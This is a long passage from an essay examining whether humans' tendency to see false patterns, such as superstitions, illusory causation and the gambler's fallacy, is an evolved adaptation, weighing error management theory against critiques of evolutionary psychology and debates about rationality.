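Joseph Williams and Thomas Griffiths argued in a 2013 paper, *Why are people bad at detecting randomness?*, that even someone with the right idea of randomness would often struggle to recognise it. A random process is a special case of a more general one, just as a fair coin is one of many possible coins with different chances of heads. Some of those coins are nearly fair and could produce any sequence almost as easily as a fair coin could, so a random sequence can never provide strong evidence that it is random.

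A few tosses can give much stronger evidence that a coin is biased than that it is fair. Suppose that a coin is either fair or has an unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Five heads in ten tosses are 2.7 times as likely if the coin is fair, and no other result of ten tosses favours fairness more. An observer who first thought the two possibilities equally likely would end up at most 73% sure that the coin was fair. But ten heads in a row are 93 times as likely under the second possibility. Even 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads favour the fair coin by only 8 to 1.

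A careful observer of a fair coin will therefore remain somewhat suspicious of it for a long time. Williams and Griffiths reported that, in experiments, people's judgements of randomness depended on how strong the evidence was. This explanation uses the first premise of the lion argument, that the evidence is ambiguous, but does not need the second. On its own, though, it predicts uncertainty, so it does not explain why some people become convinced of a streak, or why they mistake mildly alternating sequences for random ones.

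### Remedies that do nothing

Superstitions and quack medicine usually involve two things that happen together, such as taking a pill and getting better. Spanish psychologists including Helena Matute and Fernando Blanco have studied how people come to believe that one thing causes another when it doesn't, which they call an illusion of causality. In a typical experiment, volunteers read the records of fictitious patients one by one, which show whether each patient took a remedy and whether they recovered. The volunteers then rate how well the remedy works.

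To judge a remedy, we need to know its contingency, which is the share of patients who recover with it minus the share who recover without it. If the contingency is zero, nothing suggests that the remedy works. This invented table shows two useless remedies, each tried on 80 out of 100 patients.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Share who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mild illness* | | | |
| Took the remedy | 64 | 16 | 80% |
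| Took nothing | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| *Stubborn illness* | | | |
| Took the remedy | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Took nothing | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The contingency is zero for both illnesses. But volunteers who see records like those for the mild illness tend to rate the remedy as effective, while ratings are much lower when recoveries are rare. The illusion is also stronger when more patients take the remedy. Volunteers seem to give too much weight to the 64 patients who took the remedy and recovered, and too little to the 16 who recovered without it. Skinner's pigeons were in a similar position, since the food kept coming whatever they did.

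The lion argument does not predict this pattern. Trusting a useless pill, or overlooking a useful one, does no more harm when the illness is mild than when it is stubborn. If anything, a stubborn illness gives people more reason to fear missing a cure. Learning explains the pattern better. A learner who credits whatever was present when a patient recovered will credit the pill along with everything else, and she can find out that people recover without it only from untreated patients. The more often people take the pill, the fewer untreated patients she sees.

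The illusion is also more reasonable than it looks because the numbers are small. If 70% of people recovered from the mild illness without treatment, at least 16 out of 20 untreated patients would still recover about a quarter of the time. An observer who has seen only the records in the table therefore cannot rule out that the remedy raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

How much trouble a remedy is does matter at an earlier stage, when people in everyday life decide whether to take it. If it is little trouble, they may have good reason always to take it, like the hunter with her ritual, and so never find out that it does nothing. In versions of the experiment in which volunteers chose who got the remedy, those who gave it most often tended to have the strongest illusions that it worked. A forager who runs from every rustle has the same problem, because she never stays to see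 when it was only the wind. A sensible precaution can therefore lead to a false belief without any bias in how people weigh evidence. Selection would only have had to favour the precaution, and this may be the most plausible route from false alarms that do little harm to mistaken beliefs about causes.

False alarms of this sort can also make people miss real patterns. In 2015 Ion Yarritu, Matute and David Luque led some volunteers to believe strongly in a useless medicine and others only weakly. The volunteers then saw patients who took that medicine together with a second one that worked. The strong believers were slower to recognise that the second medicine was effective, apparently because they gave the first one part of the credit. Popular versions of the lion argument leave out this effect and treat false beliefs in patterns as doing little harm.

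### Patterns that people miss

The alternating slot machine is one of several cases in which people miss a real pattern. In 1982 Dennis Jennings, Teresa Amabile and Lee Ross showed people pairs of numbers, drawings of men holding walking sticks of different lengths, and other paired items, and asked them to rate how closely the two halves of each pair were related. People barely noticed correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, and reliably noticed a relationship only when the correlation reached about 0.6 or 0.7. If two events each happen half the time, a correlation of 0.6 means that they match four times out of five. Many of the relationships that matter in medicine and social life are much weaker than that.

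Jennings and colleagues also asked people to estimate correlations without any data, for qualities they already had theories about, such as whether a child who is honest in one situation will be honest in another. People's estimates were much too high. In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed students patients' drawings paired at random with symptoms. The students reported that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, as they had expected, although the pairings contained no such link. People thus tend to see the patterns they expect and miss the ones they don't. This fits the experiments on expected agents and faces better than it fits a general readiness to see patterns.

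A defender of the lion argument could fairly apply the threshold rule and say that noticing weak correlations between numbers brought too little benefit for selection to lower the threshold for them. But just as little is at stake in coin tosses, so the argument would then give no reason to expect people to see patterns in them.

People can be slow to change their minds even when they know what to look for. In a 1968 chapter, the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment with two bags of 1,000 poker chips. One bag has 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other has 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. With four more red chips than blue, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which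 is a probability of 97%. Most people say between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people needed between two and five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

An ancestor who underweighted signs of lions as people underweight draws of poker chips would have been in danger. If lions cause 1 rustle in 100, evidence as strong as those 12 chips should raise the chance of a lion to about 23%. Someone who treats that evidence as favouring a lion by only 3 to 1, as an answer of 75% implies, will put the chance at 3%. If staying when there is a lion is 20 times as bad as running when there isn't, a forager should run whenever the chance is above 4.8%, so one who underweights the evidence this much will stay when she should run. The laboratory setting may cause some of this conservatism. In 2010 Adam Corner, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn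 argued that participants are often sceptical of what experimenters tell them, and that people who doubt their evidence are right to discount it.

In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed an explanation for both conservatism and the law of small numbers, which seem to conflict because the law has people making too much of a few observations. They suggested that people attend to how striking the evidence is and neglect how much of it there is. Suppose that a coin comes down on one side 60% of the time, but we don't know which side. If three tosses are all heads, the chance that it favours heads is 77%. If 17 out of 30 are heads, the chance is 84%, yet people tend to find the three heads more convincing. This predicts too much confidence when a small sample is extreme, and too little when a large one is nearly balanced. The lion argument doesn't explain the second kind of error, except by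 supposing that it did not harm our ancestors.

Fire is a harder case for the evolutionary explanation, because fire can kill and our ancestors lived with it for a very long time. In an experiment published in 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% left to report the smoke within six minutes. Of those sitting with two people who were working with the experimenters and ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Those who stayed explained the smoke as, for example, steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

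The threshold rule can accommodate this. Calm companions are evidence that nothing is wrong, just as a redshank has less reason to fly when only one of its neighbours does. Raising a false alarm in front of strangers is embarrassing, which makes it worse relative to missing a real fire. People who have sat through many fire drills have also learned that most alarms don't mean there is a fire. But these explanations depend on what the students knew and stood to lose that afternoon, not on an inherited readiness to over-detect. A quarter of the students who were alone still sat in the smoke for six minutes, although they had no calm companions to mislead them and nobody to embarrass themselves in front of.

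## The objection that this is a just-so story

The threshold rule could explain both why some students reported the smoke and why others stayed in their seats. Critics can object that an explanation that fits whatever people do is a just-so story, meaning that it agrees with the known facts but nobody has tested it against the alternatives. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how the camel got its hump and the leopard got its spots.

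### Spandrels and small samples

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known case against such explanations in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on rounded arches always creates these spaces, but mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might suppose the architect designed them to hold pictures.

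Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often make the visitor's mistake. *Tyrannosaurus* no doubt did something with its tiny front legs, but the legs may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of its head and hind limbs. So a past use is not enough to make a trait an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition, under which a trait is an adaptation for a task only if a population has it now because selection once favoured it for performing that task.

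The lion story describes one way that seeing too many patterns could have helped our ancestors. But anyone who learns from a few examples will see some false patterns, even if seeing a false pattern is no worse than missing a real one. Suppose a hunter attends to 100 signs, such as a bird's call or a ring around the moon. Twenty of them are real, and good hunting follows them nine times in ten. The other 80 are useless, and good hunting follows them half the time, as it does on any other day. She has seen each sign three times, and believes in a sign if it is more likely to be real than useless. She should therefore believe only in the signs that good hunting followed all three times, which will include about 15 of the real ones and 10 of the useless ones. She ends up with about 10 false patterns and 5 missed ones, although she has treated the two errors as equally bad. If she had seen each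 sign ten times, the same rule would leave her with about 4 false patterns and 1 missed one.

On this account, selection favoured fast learning, and false patterns are a by-product, as Beck and Forstmeier argued about superstition. Unlike the lion argument, it predicts that people will see false patterns as readily in harmless matters as in dangerous ones, and will see fewer as they gain experience. Müller and Hartmann's volunteers reported more houses than faces in pictures of pure noise, which fits this account at least as well as it fits the lion argument.

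One reply is that the by-product account is also a hypothesis and needs its own evidence. In a 2002 article on the standards for identifying adaptations, Paul Andrews, Steven Gangestad and Dan Matthews argued that nobody can establish that a trait is a by-product without first considering and rejecting adaptive explanations. That seems right, so neither account should be accepted by default. The by-product account also relies on evolution. In *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2023), Nettle and Scott-Phillips argue that almost any psychology that gives mental mechanisms a function relies on natural selection, whether or not it mentions it. The two accounts of false patterns disagree about whether selection favoured quick learning or jumpiness.

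### Numbers that nobody has

The lion argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured: how much a needless run reduced an ancestor's chances of raising children, how much missing a lion reduced them, and how many rustles came from lions. Rough guesses are not enough, because the best response can change with these values. If missing a lion is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the forager should run from a rustle when lions cause 1 in 100, but not when they cause 1 in 1,000.

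Defenders answer that we know a good deal about how our ancestors lived. Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who point out that our ancestors hunted and gathered, had to cope with predators, and lived among big cats and snakes. Maung objects that such facts are too general to support claims about particular mental mechanisms. They do support the second premise of the lion argument, but they don't show whether failing to notice a lion was bad enough to outweigh the odds against one being there.

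Selection also needs heritable variation. If some people are jumpier than others only because of what happened to them in childhood, lions can kill the calm ones for a thousand generations without making anyone's grandchildren jumpier. Plant and animal breeders use a simple rule for this:

change in the next generation = heritability × (average of the parents − average of their whole generation)

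Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Suppose the people who survive to have children run from 5 more gusts of wind in every 100 than the average for their generation. If heritability is 0.4, their children will run from 2 more than that average. If it is zero, the children will be no jumpier than their parents' generation was.

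Measuring heritability today would not settle the matter. Maung explains that heritability can differ between environments and that estimates depend on the method. For depression, comparisons of twins and other relatives give 37%, while genetic data give 8.9%. Strong selection also tends to reduce the heritable variation in a trait. Tooby and Cosmides expect complex adaptations to be nearly universal, so finding no heritable differences in jumpiness today would be consistent with either a long history of selection by lions or no such selection.

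### Fear, optimism and the bluebirds

If nobody can measure how many times worse it is to miss a lion than to flee from nothing, a theorist can choose that ratio, z, to suit the facts. It is rational to run when the chance of a lion is above 1/(1 + z), so any threshold between 0 and 1 looks rational for some value of z. Someone who runs once the chance passes 5% is rational if z is 19, and someone who waits until it passes 90% is rational if z is one-ninth. When the theorist picks z after seeing what a person does, the person's behaviour is no evidence for the theory, because any other threshold would have fitted too.

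Gould and Lewontin illustrate this with a study of bluebirds. In the 1970s the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away. Before the eggs were laid, the returning males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. In two later tests they attacked much less. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, because afterwards the rival cannot father them. Gould and Lewontin thought the males might have recognised the stuffed bird from the first test. Barash could have checked by showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

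Another team then repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that unpaired females might be scarce in this species, so that a male who drove his mate away could not replace her. They added that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it "cannot fail in careful study". Unpaired females might have been scarce, and someone could have counted them, but the researchers had inferred the scarcity from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

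Error management theory faces the same difficulty when it predicts that people will be fearful about lions and optimistic about courtship. It can reasonably predict opposite biases where opposite mistakes are worse, just as physicists can predict that a stone will sink and a cork will float. But physicists can measure the density of each object first. For optimism, the theory's supporters have had to infer which mistake is worse from cases where the bias is already known.

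Psychologists call people unrealistically optimistic when they underestimate the chance that bad things will happen to them or overestimate the chance of good things. Haselton and Nettle explained this as error management. They argued that when failure does little harm and success brings a large gain, someone who overrates her chances will try more often and do better than a realist. *Born to be Biased?* (Jefferson, 2017) examines whether the evidence supports this explanation.

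The first problem is that most of these beliefs do not lead to a particular action. A grazing animal that sees a predator runs, so we can ask how much a needless run harms it. A man who thinks he is less likely than average to be mugged may carry a spray and avoid dark streets, or he may do nothing because he thinks his neighbourhood is safe. Until we know which, we can't say how much a mistake would harm him.

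When we know what action a belief leads to, that action sometimes contradicts the theory. Jefferson cites a study of a flu outbreak at a college, in which unrealistically optimistic students were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. Washing one's hands takes seconds and a week of fever is much worse, so under the smoke detector principle students should overrate their risk. Haselton and Nettle had anticipated such cases and suggested that people are really optimistic about how well their healthy habits work. That does not fit students who were less inclined to practice those habits. Optimism can also make failure more expensive, as when the founder of a hopeless business keeps putting in money.

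Jefferson admits that the findings on health are mixed, and that one study of men with HIV linked optimism to healthier behaviour. Cases where optimism fails to help would not refute the theory anyway, since optimism might still have been beneficial on average. The evidence on what makes optimism rise and fall is more damaging. People become less optimistic when they have more information or expect to justify their predictions. They become more optimistic when they can easily picture the sort of person who suffers the misfortune and see that they are different. These influences have little to do with how little a person loses by trying or how much they gain by succeeding. The theory did better on one point. If optimism were a way of denying unwelcome truths, more serious misfortunes should produce more of it, but they generally do not.

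Jefferson thinks a fair test would ask people to predict outcomes in the near future and tell them what they could do about those outcomes. Researchers could then see whether optimism appears when people have little to lose by trying and much to gain, and fades otherwise. If it did not, that would count against the theory.

### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith raised a more general difficulty in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). To explain a present habit of mind by selection in the Stone Age, a researcher has to show that the mechanism behind the habit does the job selection favoured in an ancestral mechanism, and does so because it descends from that mechanism. The researcher also has to work out which ancestral mechanism corresponds to which modern one. Smith calls this the matching problem and thinks evolutionary psychologists have no way to solve it.

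A specialised skill can look like a product of natural selection without being one. Reading is an example. Literate people have a patch of the brain, the visual word form area, that specialises in recognising written words. Writing is less than 6,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built this area, so experience must have adapted older tissue to the job. Experience might also have produced some of our specialised skills with faces or snakes. It is circular to assume that ancient minds worked like ours and then explain our minds by theirs. Maung calls this the Flintstones fallacy, a term borrowed from the philosopher Jan Sleutels.

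In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), written for the organisation ProSocial World, Smith argues that our ancestors' need to escape predators doesn't show that selection gave them a predator-evasion mechanism, because the problem can be described as broadly or as narrowly as one likes. Escaping predators could be part of a single problem of avoiding danger, or it could be several problems, one for each kind of predator. Unless there is a fact about which description is right, there is no fact about which mechanism to look for.

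Biologists normally test evolutionary explanations with fossils, experiments, comparisons between species, and models of what would have worked best. Smith argues that these methods fail for the human mind because thoughts leave no clear fossils, most of the relevant experiments on people would be unethical, and our closest living relatives are too distant and behave too differently for a useful comparison.

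Edward Hagen, an evolutionary anthropologist, replied in ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?* with an example that Smith accepts. She finds it highly plausible that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because mammals and birds all have it. Nobody has examined the reflexes of extinct animals, so she must think that comparing living species is enough to match a present mechanism with an ancestral one. If that works for blinking, Hagen argues, it can work for memory, attachment and fear. He also says that scientists don't need direct evidence for every implication of a hypothesis if the hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals.

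The biologist Jerry Coyne made a similar reply in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), a post on his blog *Why Evolution Is True*. He suggests that by Smith's standard, we could not trust any family tree of species without a complete set of fossils. Yet he also thinks that a lot of evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling based on small samples.

These replies seem to me to defeat the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible, but they support some parts of the lion argument much more than others. Many species flee when there is no threat, so the comparative method gives good reason to think that our ancestors did too. But Maung points out that although the bodily machinery of alarm is older than the apes, explaining a racing heart doesn't explain an anxiety disorder, which involves much else. By the same reasoning, an inherited readiness to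 jump at a rustle doesn't explain belief in a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks. No other animal has conspiracy theories to compare with ours. Hagen concedes that traits found only in people are harder to match, and says that the genetic evidence on language, his main example, is only suggestive so far.

### One mechanism or many

How far a bias could spread depends on whether the mind uses the same machinery for lions and coin tosses. Tooby and Cosmides hold that the mind consists of many special-purpose programs, each built by selection for its own problem, just as selection built the heart to pump blood and the liver to remove poisons. Their critics think that general abilities account for much of what the mind does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher David Buller, who observes that the immune system makes a different antibody for each germ but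 is a single system that can deal with germs it has never met. Richard Samuels, another philosopher, suggests that the mind may store specialised knowledge but reason about it with general-purpose methods.

The lion argument has a problem whether people detect patterns with special-purpose or general machinery. If the machinery is special-purpose, the bias would be confined to predators. If it is general, the bias could spread to other patterns, but lions would then be only one influence on the threshold for seeing a pattern.

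An invented calculation shows how much that matters. If the forager for whom a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm had only lions to think about, she would do best to run from 58% of gusts. Suppose she must also use the same threshold for 10,000 everyday judgements each season, such as whether a track is fresh. The pattern is real in half of these, either kind of error is as bad as one needless run, and the evidence is as ambiguous as the rustles. If these were her only judgements, the best threshold would give false alarms in 31% of the cases where there is no pattern. The best single threshold for both purposes raises that to 37%, so lions would have made her only slightly more inclined to see patterns in general. With 1,000 everyday judgements, the figure would be 51%, and the bias would be obvious. The general version of the lion argument is therefore coherent, but its strength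 depends on how many everyday judgements people made, which is yet another number from the past.

There may be no sharp line between general and specialised machinery. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* suggests that several related selection pressures could together produce a fairly general mechanism, and that in many cases nobody could say firmly whether the result was general or specialised. Burke (2014), in *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?*, thinks researchers can leave the question open. His example is again the immune system, which uses the bloodstream to reach an infection. Whether we count the bloodstream as part of the immune system makes no difference to how either works. That is sensible advice for most purposes, but the fourth premise of the lion argument needs an answer, because it says that a bias about predators now operates far beyond them.

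### Mismatch

Defenders often explain biases that do people no good by saying that the world has changed. They call such a bias a mismatch, meaning a trait that helped in past environments but works badly in present ones. The usual example is a taste for sugar, which helped when sweet food was scarce but makes people ill now that sweet food is everywhere. Jefferson notes that supporters of error management could say the same about optimism, although they have so far applied their theory to modern goals such as success at college.

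Nettle and Scott-Phillips, who are sympathetic to evolutionary explanations, think the simple story about sugar is wrong. Researchers have known for decades that people have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they eat. And obesity in rich countries mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, while people who can afford whatever they like tend to be slimmer. In a better evolutionary account, appetite would adjust to how reliable the food supply seems, which the simple story leaves out.

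Something similar may be true of jumpiness. If selection fixed one low threshold in everybody, people in cities should be as jumpy as people who live among lions, which is too jumpy for where they live. If selection instead gave people the ability to learn how dangerous their surroundings are, a child who grows up in a safe city should become calmer, and any over-detection that remained would need another explanation. Researchers could compare the two groups, but they would have to test sensitivity and threshold separately, since people who live with lions are probably better at hearing them.

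Without such a test, mismatch is hard to distinguish from its rivals. Maung, following the philosopher Dominic Murphy, describes three evolutionary explanations of a mental disorder. Applied to someone who sees threats everywhere, the explanations are that the person's threat detection is broken, that it works as it always did but in an environment it doesn't suit, or that it still does more good than harm. All three can start from the same story about an ancestor watching for lions in the grass.

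### What would count as evidence

Evolutionary hypotheses about minds can make risky predictions, and Burke gives a good example. He and a colleague found that regent honeyeaters, Australian birds that feed on nectar, learned more easily to avoid a feeder where they had just eaten than to return to it. This makes sense because a visit empties a flower. But flowers refill, so the researchers predicted that after a long enough delay the birds would learn more easily to return. They did, even though they had grown up in captivity and never had the chance to learn how fast flowers refill. General theories of memory did not predict this reversal. In a related species, the noisy miner, the tendency to avoid a recent feeding place appeared with nectar but not with invertebrates, whose supply doesn't renew in the same way.

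Supporters of the lion argument have also made predictions before seeing the data. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would doubt men's commitment, and found that they did. Other predictions have failed, including one that fear would make people more likely to see agents in moving dots. Such failures partly answer Gould and Lewontin, because they show that the argument can be tested when somebody states it precisely. But this holds only if the argument's defenders accept the results and don't afterwards change their assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is.

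Hagen lists four kinds of evidence for a psychological adaptation. Our ancestors must have faced a particular problem, and solving it must have helped them survive and reproduce. People now must be able to solve precisely that problem, and the ability must develop reliably in nearly everyone. Quick detection of snakes does fairly well on all four. Over-detection of patterns in general does badly, because "finding patterns" is hardly a particular problem, and because people miss mild alternation in a sequence and infer too little from a handful of poker chips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers such as Elisabeth Lloyd and Buller also argue that an ability's presence in nearly everyone is weak evidence, because shared experience could spread a preference all over the world without its being an adaptation.

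Burke concedes that his field compares species too rarely, and *Evo Devo meets the mind* argues that it may be easier to show that two species inherited a trait from a common ancestor than to show what the trait was for. Experiments that vary the stakes are easier to run on people, but they need careful interpretation because people respond to the stakes in front of them, as Efferson and colleagues found. An inherited bias would be whatever remained after people had adjusted for those stakes.

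The table sets out some tests that could tell the lion argument apart from its rivals.

| Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| People sort dim pictures of snakes and sticks, half of each, with equal penalties for both errors | They call more sticks snakes than snakes sticks, and show no such bias with harmless look-alikes | They make both errors equally often, or are just as biased about harmless things |
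| Infants and people who have never met the danger take a version of the same test | The bias is there before the experience | The bias appears only with experience |
| Related species with and without a long history of a predator respond to ambiguous signs of it | Those with the history respond to weaker evidence, even when raised in captivity | They differ only in how well they tell the signs apart, or in what they have learned |
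| The same people judge rustles, faces and coin tosses | Those with a low threshold for one have a low threshold for the others | Thresholds for the three are unrelated |

The first three rows test whether selection left people over-detecting dangers, and the fourth tests whether the bias spread to things that are not dangerous. A general learner could also pass the fourth test, so a positive result there would support the lion argument only if the first three results also supported it.

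The most demanding test would involve a judgement for which false alarms probably did more harm than misses. In a small band, for example, a person who wrongly accused a companion of stealing food might lose an ally or start a feud, while one who overlooked a real theft lost a meal. If false accusations did do more harm, error management theory predicts that people will be slow to see theft, whereas the popular version of the lion argument predicts that they will see it everywhere. Anthropologists who work with foraging peoples could estimate the harm from each kind of error for a list of such judgements before anyone measured the biases, so that the theory could not be made to fit either result.

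## Whether an evolutionary origin makes an error reasonable

Suppose that every test in the table supported the lion argument, and that selection did leave people seeing plots and omens that are not there. According to the fifth premise, this would explain such errors and perhaps excuse them. Whether it excuses them depends on what counts as reasoning well, a question that experiments with snakes and sticks cannot settle.

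### The favourable reading

Haselton and Nettle conclude from error management theory that bias is "no longer a shortcoming in rational behavior" but an adaptation to an uncertain world, and they apply this to superstition. In experiments by Matute in the 1990s, people who faced events they could not control developed small rituals and a strong sense that the rituals worked. When the experimenter gave them clear feedback that their actions did nothing, the illusion disappeared and they became helpless. Depressed people often lack the illusion. Haselton and Nettle therefore call superstition "strictly speaking irrational" but also a healthy response, since pressing a useless key does little harm.

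Haselton and colleagues call a mind "adaptively rational" if it is well designed for the problems our ancestors repeatedly faced, even if it is sometimes imprecise. Like Haselton and Buss, they do not count a lapse in accuracy or logic as a design fault, though they accept that people today may have good reason to care about accuracy and logic.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends human reasoning on different grounds. Under his programme of ecological rationality, a mental short cut is rational to the degree that it suits the environment where people use it. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, describe his best-known example, though they criticise how he uses it. Americans did better than Germans when asked which of two German cities is larger. The Americans often recognised only one name and picked it, which helped because larger cities are more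 likely to be famous.

An invented example shows how knowing less can help. Ten cities make 45 pairs. A woman who has heard of five of the cities recognises exactly one name in 25 pairs, and picking that name is right 80% of the time. She recognises both names in 10 pairs, where she is right 60% of the time, and neither in the other 10, where she guesses. She should get about 31 pairs right. A man who has heard of all ten cities can never use this short cut, and if he is right 60% of the time, he should get about 27 right.

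Gigerenzer's short cut is good because it gives more true answers. Error management theory justifies a bias that gives more false answers, because those answers did less harm than the alternative. The lion argument relies on this second justification, which makes it much harder to argue that a person with the bias is being reasonable.

### The design and the person

Boudry and colleagues object that both defences can credit people with something they did not do. They apply the word "rational" only to beings that can have reasons, so a falling rock does not rationally obey the law of gravity. Natural selection has no reasons either, though it produces designs that look as if someone had thought them out. For example, some cicadas emerge every 17 years. Because 17 is a prime number, a predator whose numbers peak every five years will coincide with them only once in 85 years, but the cicadas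 deserve no credit for this.

Boudry and colleagues use the term "locus shift" for moving from the claim that a mental mechanism is well designed to the claim that the person who has it is being reasonable. This is easy to do with error management, because the same behaviour can come from a person weighing the two errors herself or from selection, without her weighing anything.

A driver who fastens her seatbelt weighs the discomfort against the risk of injury herself. Suppose one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash from which the belt would save her, and she thinks the injury would be a million times as bad as the mild discomfort of wearing it. On average, the harm the belt prevents is then ten times as great as the discomfort. She will fasten it needlessly on 99,999 trips out of 100,000, but she expects to arrive safely every time and can explain why she wears it anyway. Boudry and colleagues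 remark that a visiting alien would be very uncharitable to take this for paranoia.

A man who turns back when a black cat crosses the road also loses little by it, but he turns back because he believes that the cat brings bad luck. Perhaps selection favoured minds that form such beliefs, because ancestors who overlooked real causes did worse than those who imagined a few false ones. That would count in favour of the mechanism, but it is not among the man's reasons, and learning of it would give him no evidence about whether black cats bring bad luck. Boudry and colleagues conclude that an adaptive mechanism can produce irrational beliefs.

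Some people who believe black cats are unlucky have an excuse, but it comes from what they have been told, not from evolution. McKay and Dennett's *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief* treats what other people tell us as another source of evidence. A child whose grandmother warns her about black cats may therefore be reasoning well from bad information. Her excuse weakens as she grows up and meets people who know better.

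One could object that Boudry and colleagues ask too much, since people make many sensible judgements that they could not justify. Fielders, for example, catch a ball by running so that it stays at a constant angle in their view, and most don't know they do this. Boudry and colleagues reply that such automatic skills are neither rational nor irrational, which seems right for a forager who jumps at a rustle before she can think. A more generous standard would count a belief as reasonable whenever it comes from a method that is usually right. But that standard does not help the lion argument, because in that argument the method is usually wrong.

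A good design may also fail to serve its owner because selection favours whatever spreads genes. A bee that stings an intruder dies for the sake of sisters who share three quarters of its genes. The cost ratio in error management theory is likewise measured in surviving descendants. If men overrate women's interest because a missed chance once meant fewer children, the bias is no guide for a man who wants no children and would hate to make a colleague uncomfortable.

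### The gambler who knows the wheel

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended the gambler's fallacy, arguing that outside casinos, runs often are due to end. After five days of rain, an early human had some reason to expect sun. Boudry and colleagues accept this as an explanation of why people have the intuition. They also excuse someone who applies it to an unfamiliar machine that produces black and white balls, since for all he knows, the colors do depend on one another.

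An experienced gambler has no such excuse, because he has all the evidence he needs that earlier spins don't affect later ones. Many gamblers in his position still feel that red is due after six blacks, but ignore the feeling. Boudry and colleagues think these players are more rational than those who act on it, although all of them inherited the same intuition. Acting on it doesn't worsen the odds of a single bet, since red has an 18 in 37 chance on a European wheel whatever came before. But a player who doubles his stake because he thinks red is due doubles his expected loss.

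In their example of dice at a fair, by contrast, expecting a streak to continue can be reasonable. Suppose that one stall in 1,000 uses loaded dice that always land on 12. With fair dice, 12 comes up one time in 36. After two 12s in a row, the chance that the dice are loaded is about 56%, and after three it is 98%, so a visitor who bets on a fourth is reasoning well. The gambler and the visitor both expect the past to affect the next result, but they differ in how much they know about the device in front of them.

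### Defences that concern what people knew

Boudry and colleagues accept some of Gigerenzer's other defences, which do not rely on our ancestors. In the best-known case, Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second answer, which breaks a rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But people normally assume that a questioner tells them things for a purpose, and the description of Linda is useless if the question is only about that rule. "Probable" can also mean plausible, and "a bank teller", next to the other answer, can seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Someone who understood the question in these ways made no mistake.

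The neglect of base rates is a similar case. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test always detects it but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If a doctor tests people at random, only about 2% of those with a positive result have the disease. But patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms. If one in five patients with these symptoms has the disease, 83% of those who test positive have it, and the doctor is right to ignore the figure of one in 1,000. In an experiment by Gigerenzer and others, people used the base rate properly once they had drawn the names from an urn themselves and could see that the choice was random.

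Psychologists still dispute how far these errors disappear when experimenters ask the questions in a better way. Either way, these defences work by showing that people had reasons for their answers, which the lion argument is not meant to show.

### Can a false belief be useful in itself?

The excuse might be stronger if the false belief itself, and not only the mechanism behind it, benefited people. McKay and Dennett searched for such beliefs and found that only positive illusions met their strict conditions. They excluded reflexes and cautious policies. A visitor who trembles on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon, for example, does not think that she will fall. They also required the false belief to regularly benefit the person who holds it.

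They argue that error management mostly fails the last test. A smoke detector that goes off too often is better than one that misses fires, but one that caught every fire without false alarms would be better still. Similarly, a forager benefits from being quick to suspect lions, but not from any particular false alarm.

McKay and Dennett's most striking evidence for positive illusions comes from a study of gay men in the late 1980s who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Those who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than those who accepted it least, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and reported health. The study was observational, so some of the men may have been pessimistic because they sensed a decline that the researchers had not measured.

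Commentators on McKay and Dennett's paper disagreed about how common useful false beliefs are and whether positive illusions are among them. Cokely and Feltz thought useful false beliefs far more common than the paper allowed, but warned that some apparent illusions are statistical effects. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, nine out of ten really are better than average. McKay and Dennett answered that people also overrate themselves on traits with less skewed distributions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) agreed that successful belief systems rely heavily on falsehoods, but found the case for positive illusions weak. Schloss and Murray (2010) argued that even if there are few kinds of useful false belief, there may be many such beliefs, and that harmless ones may also be common because selection does not act against them.

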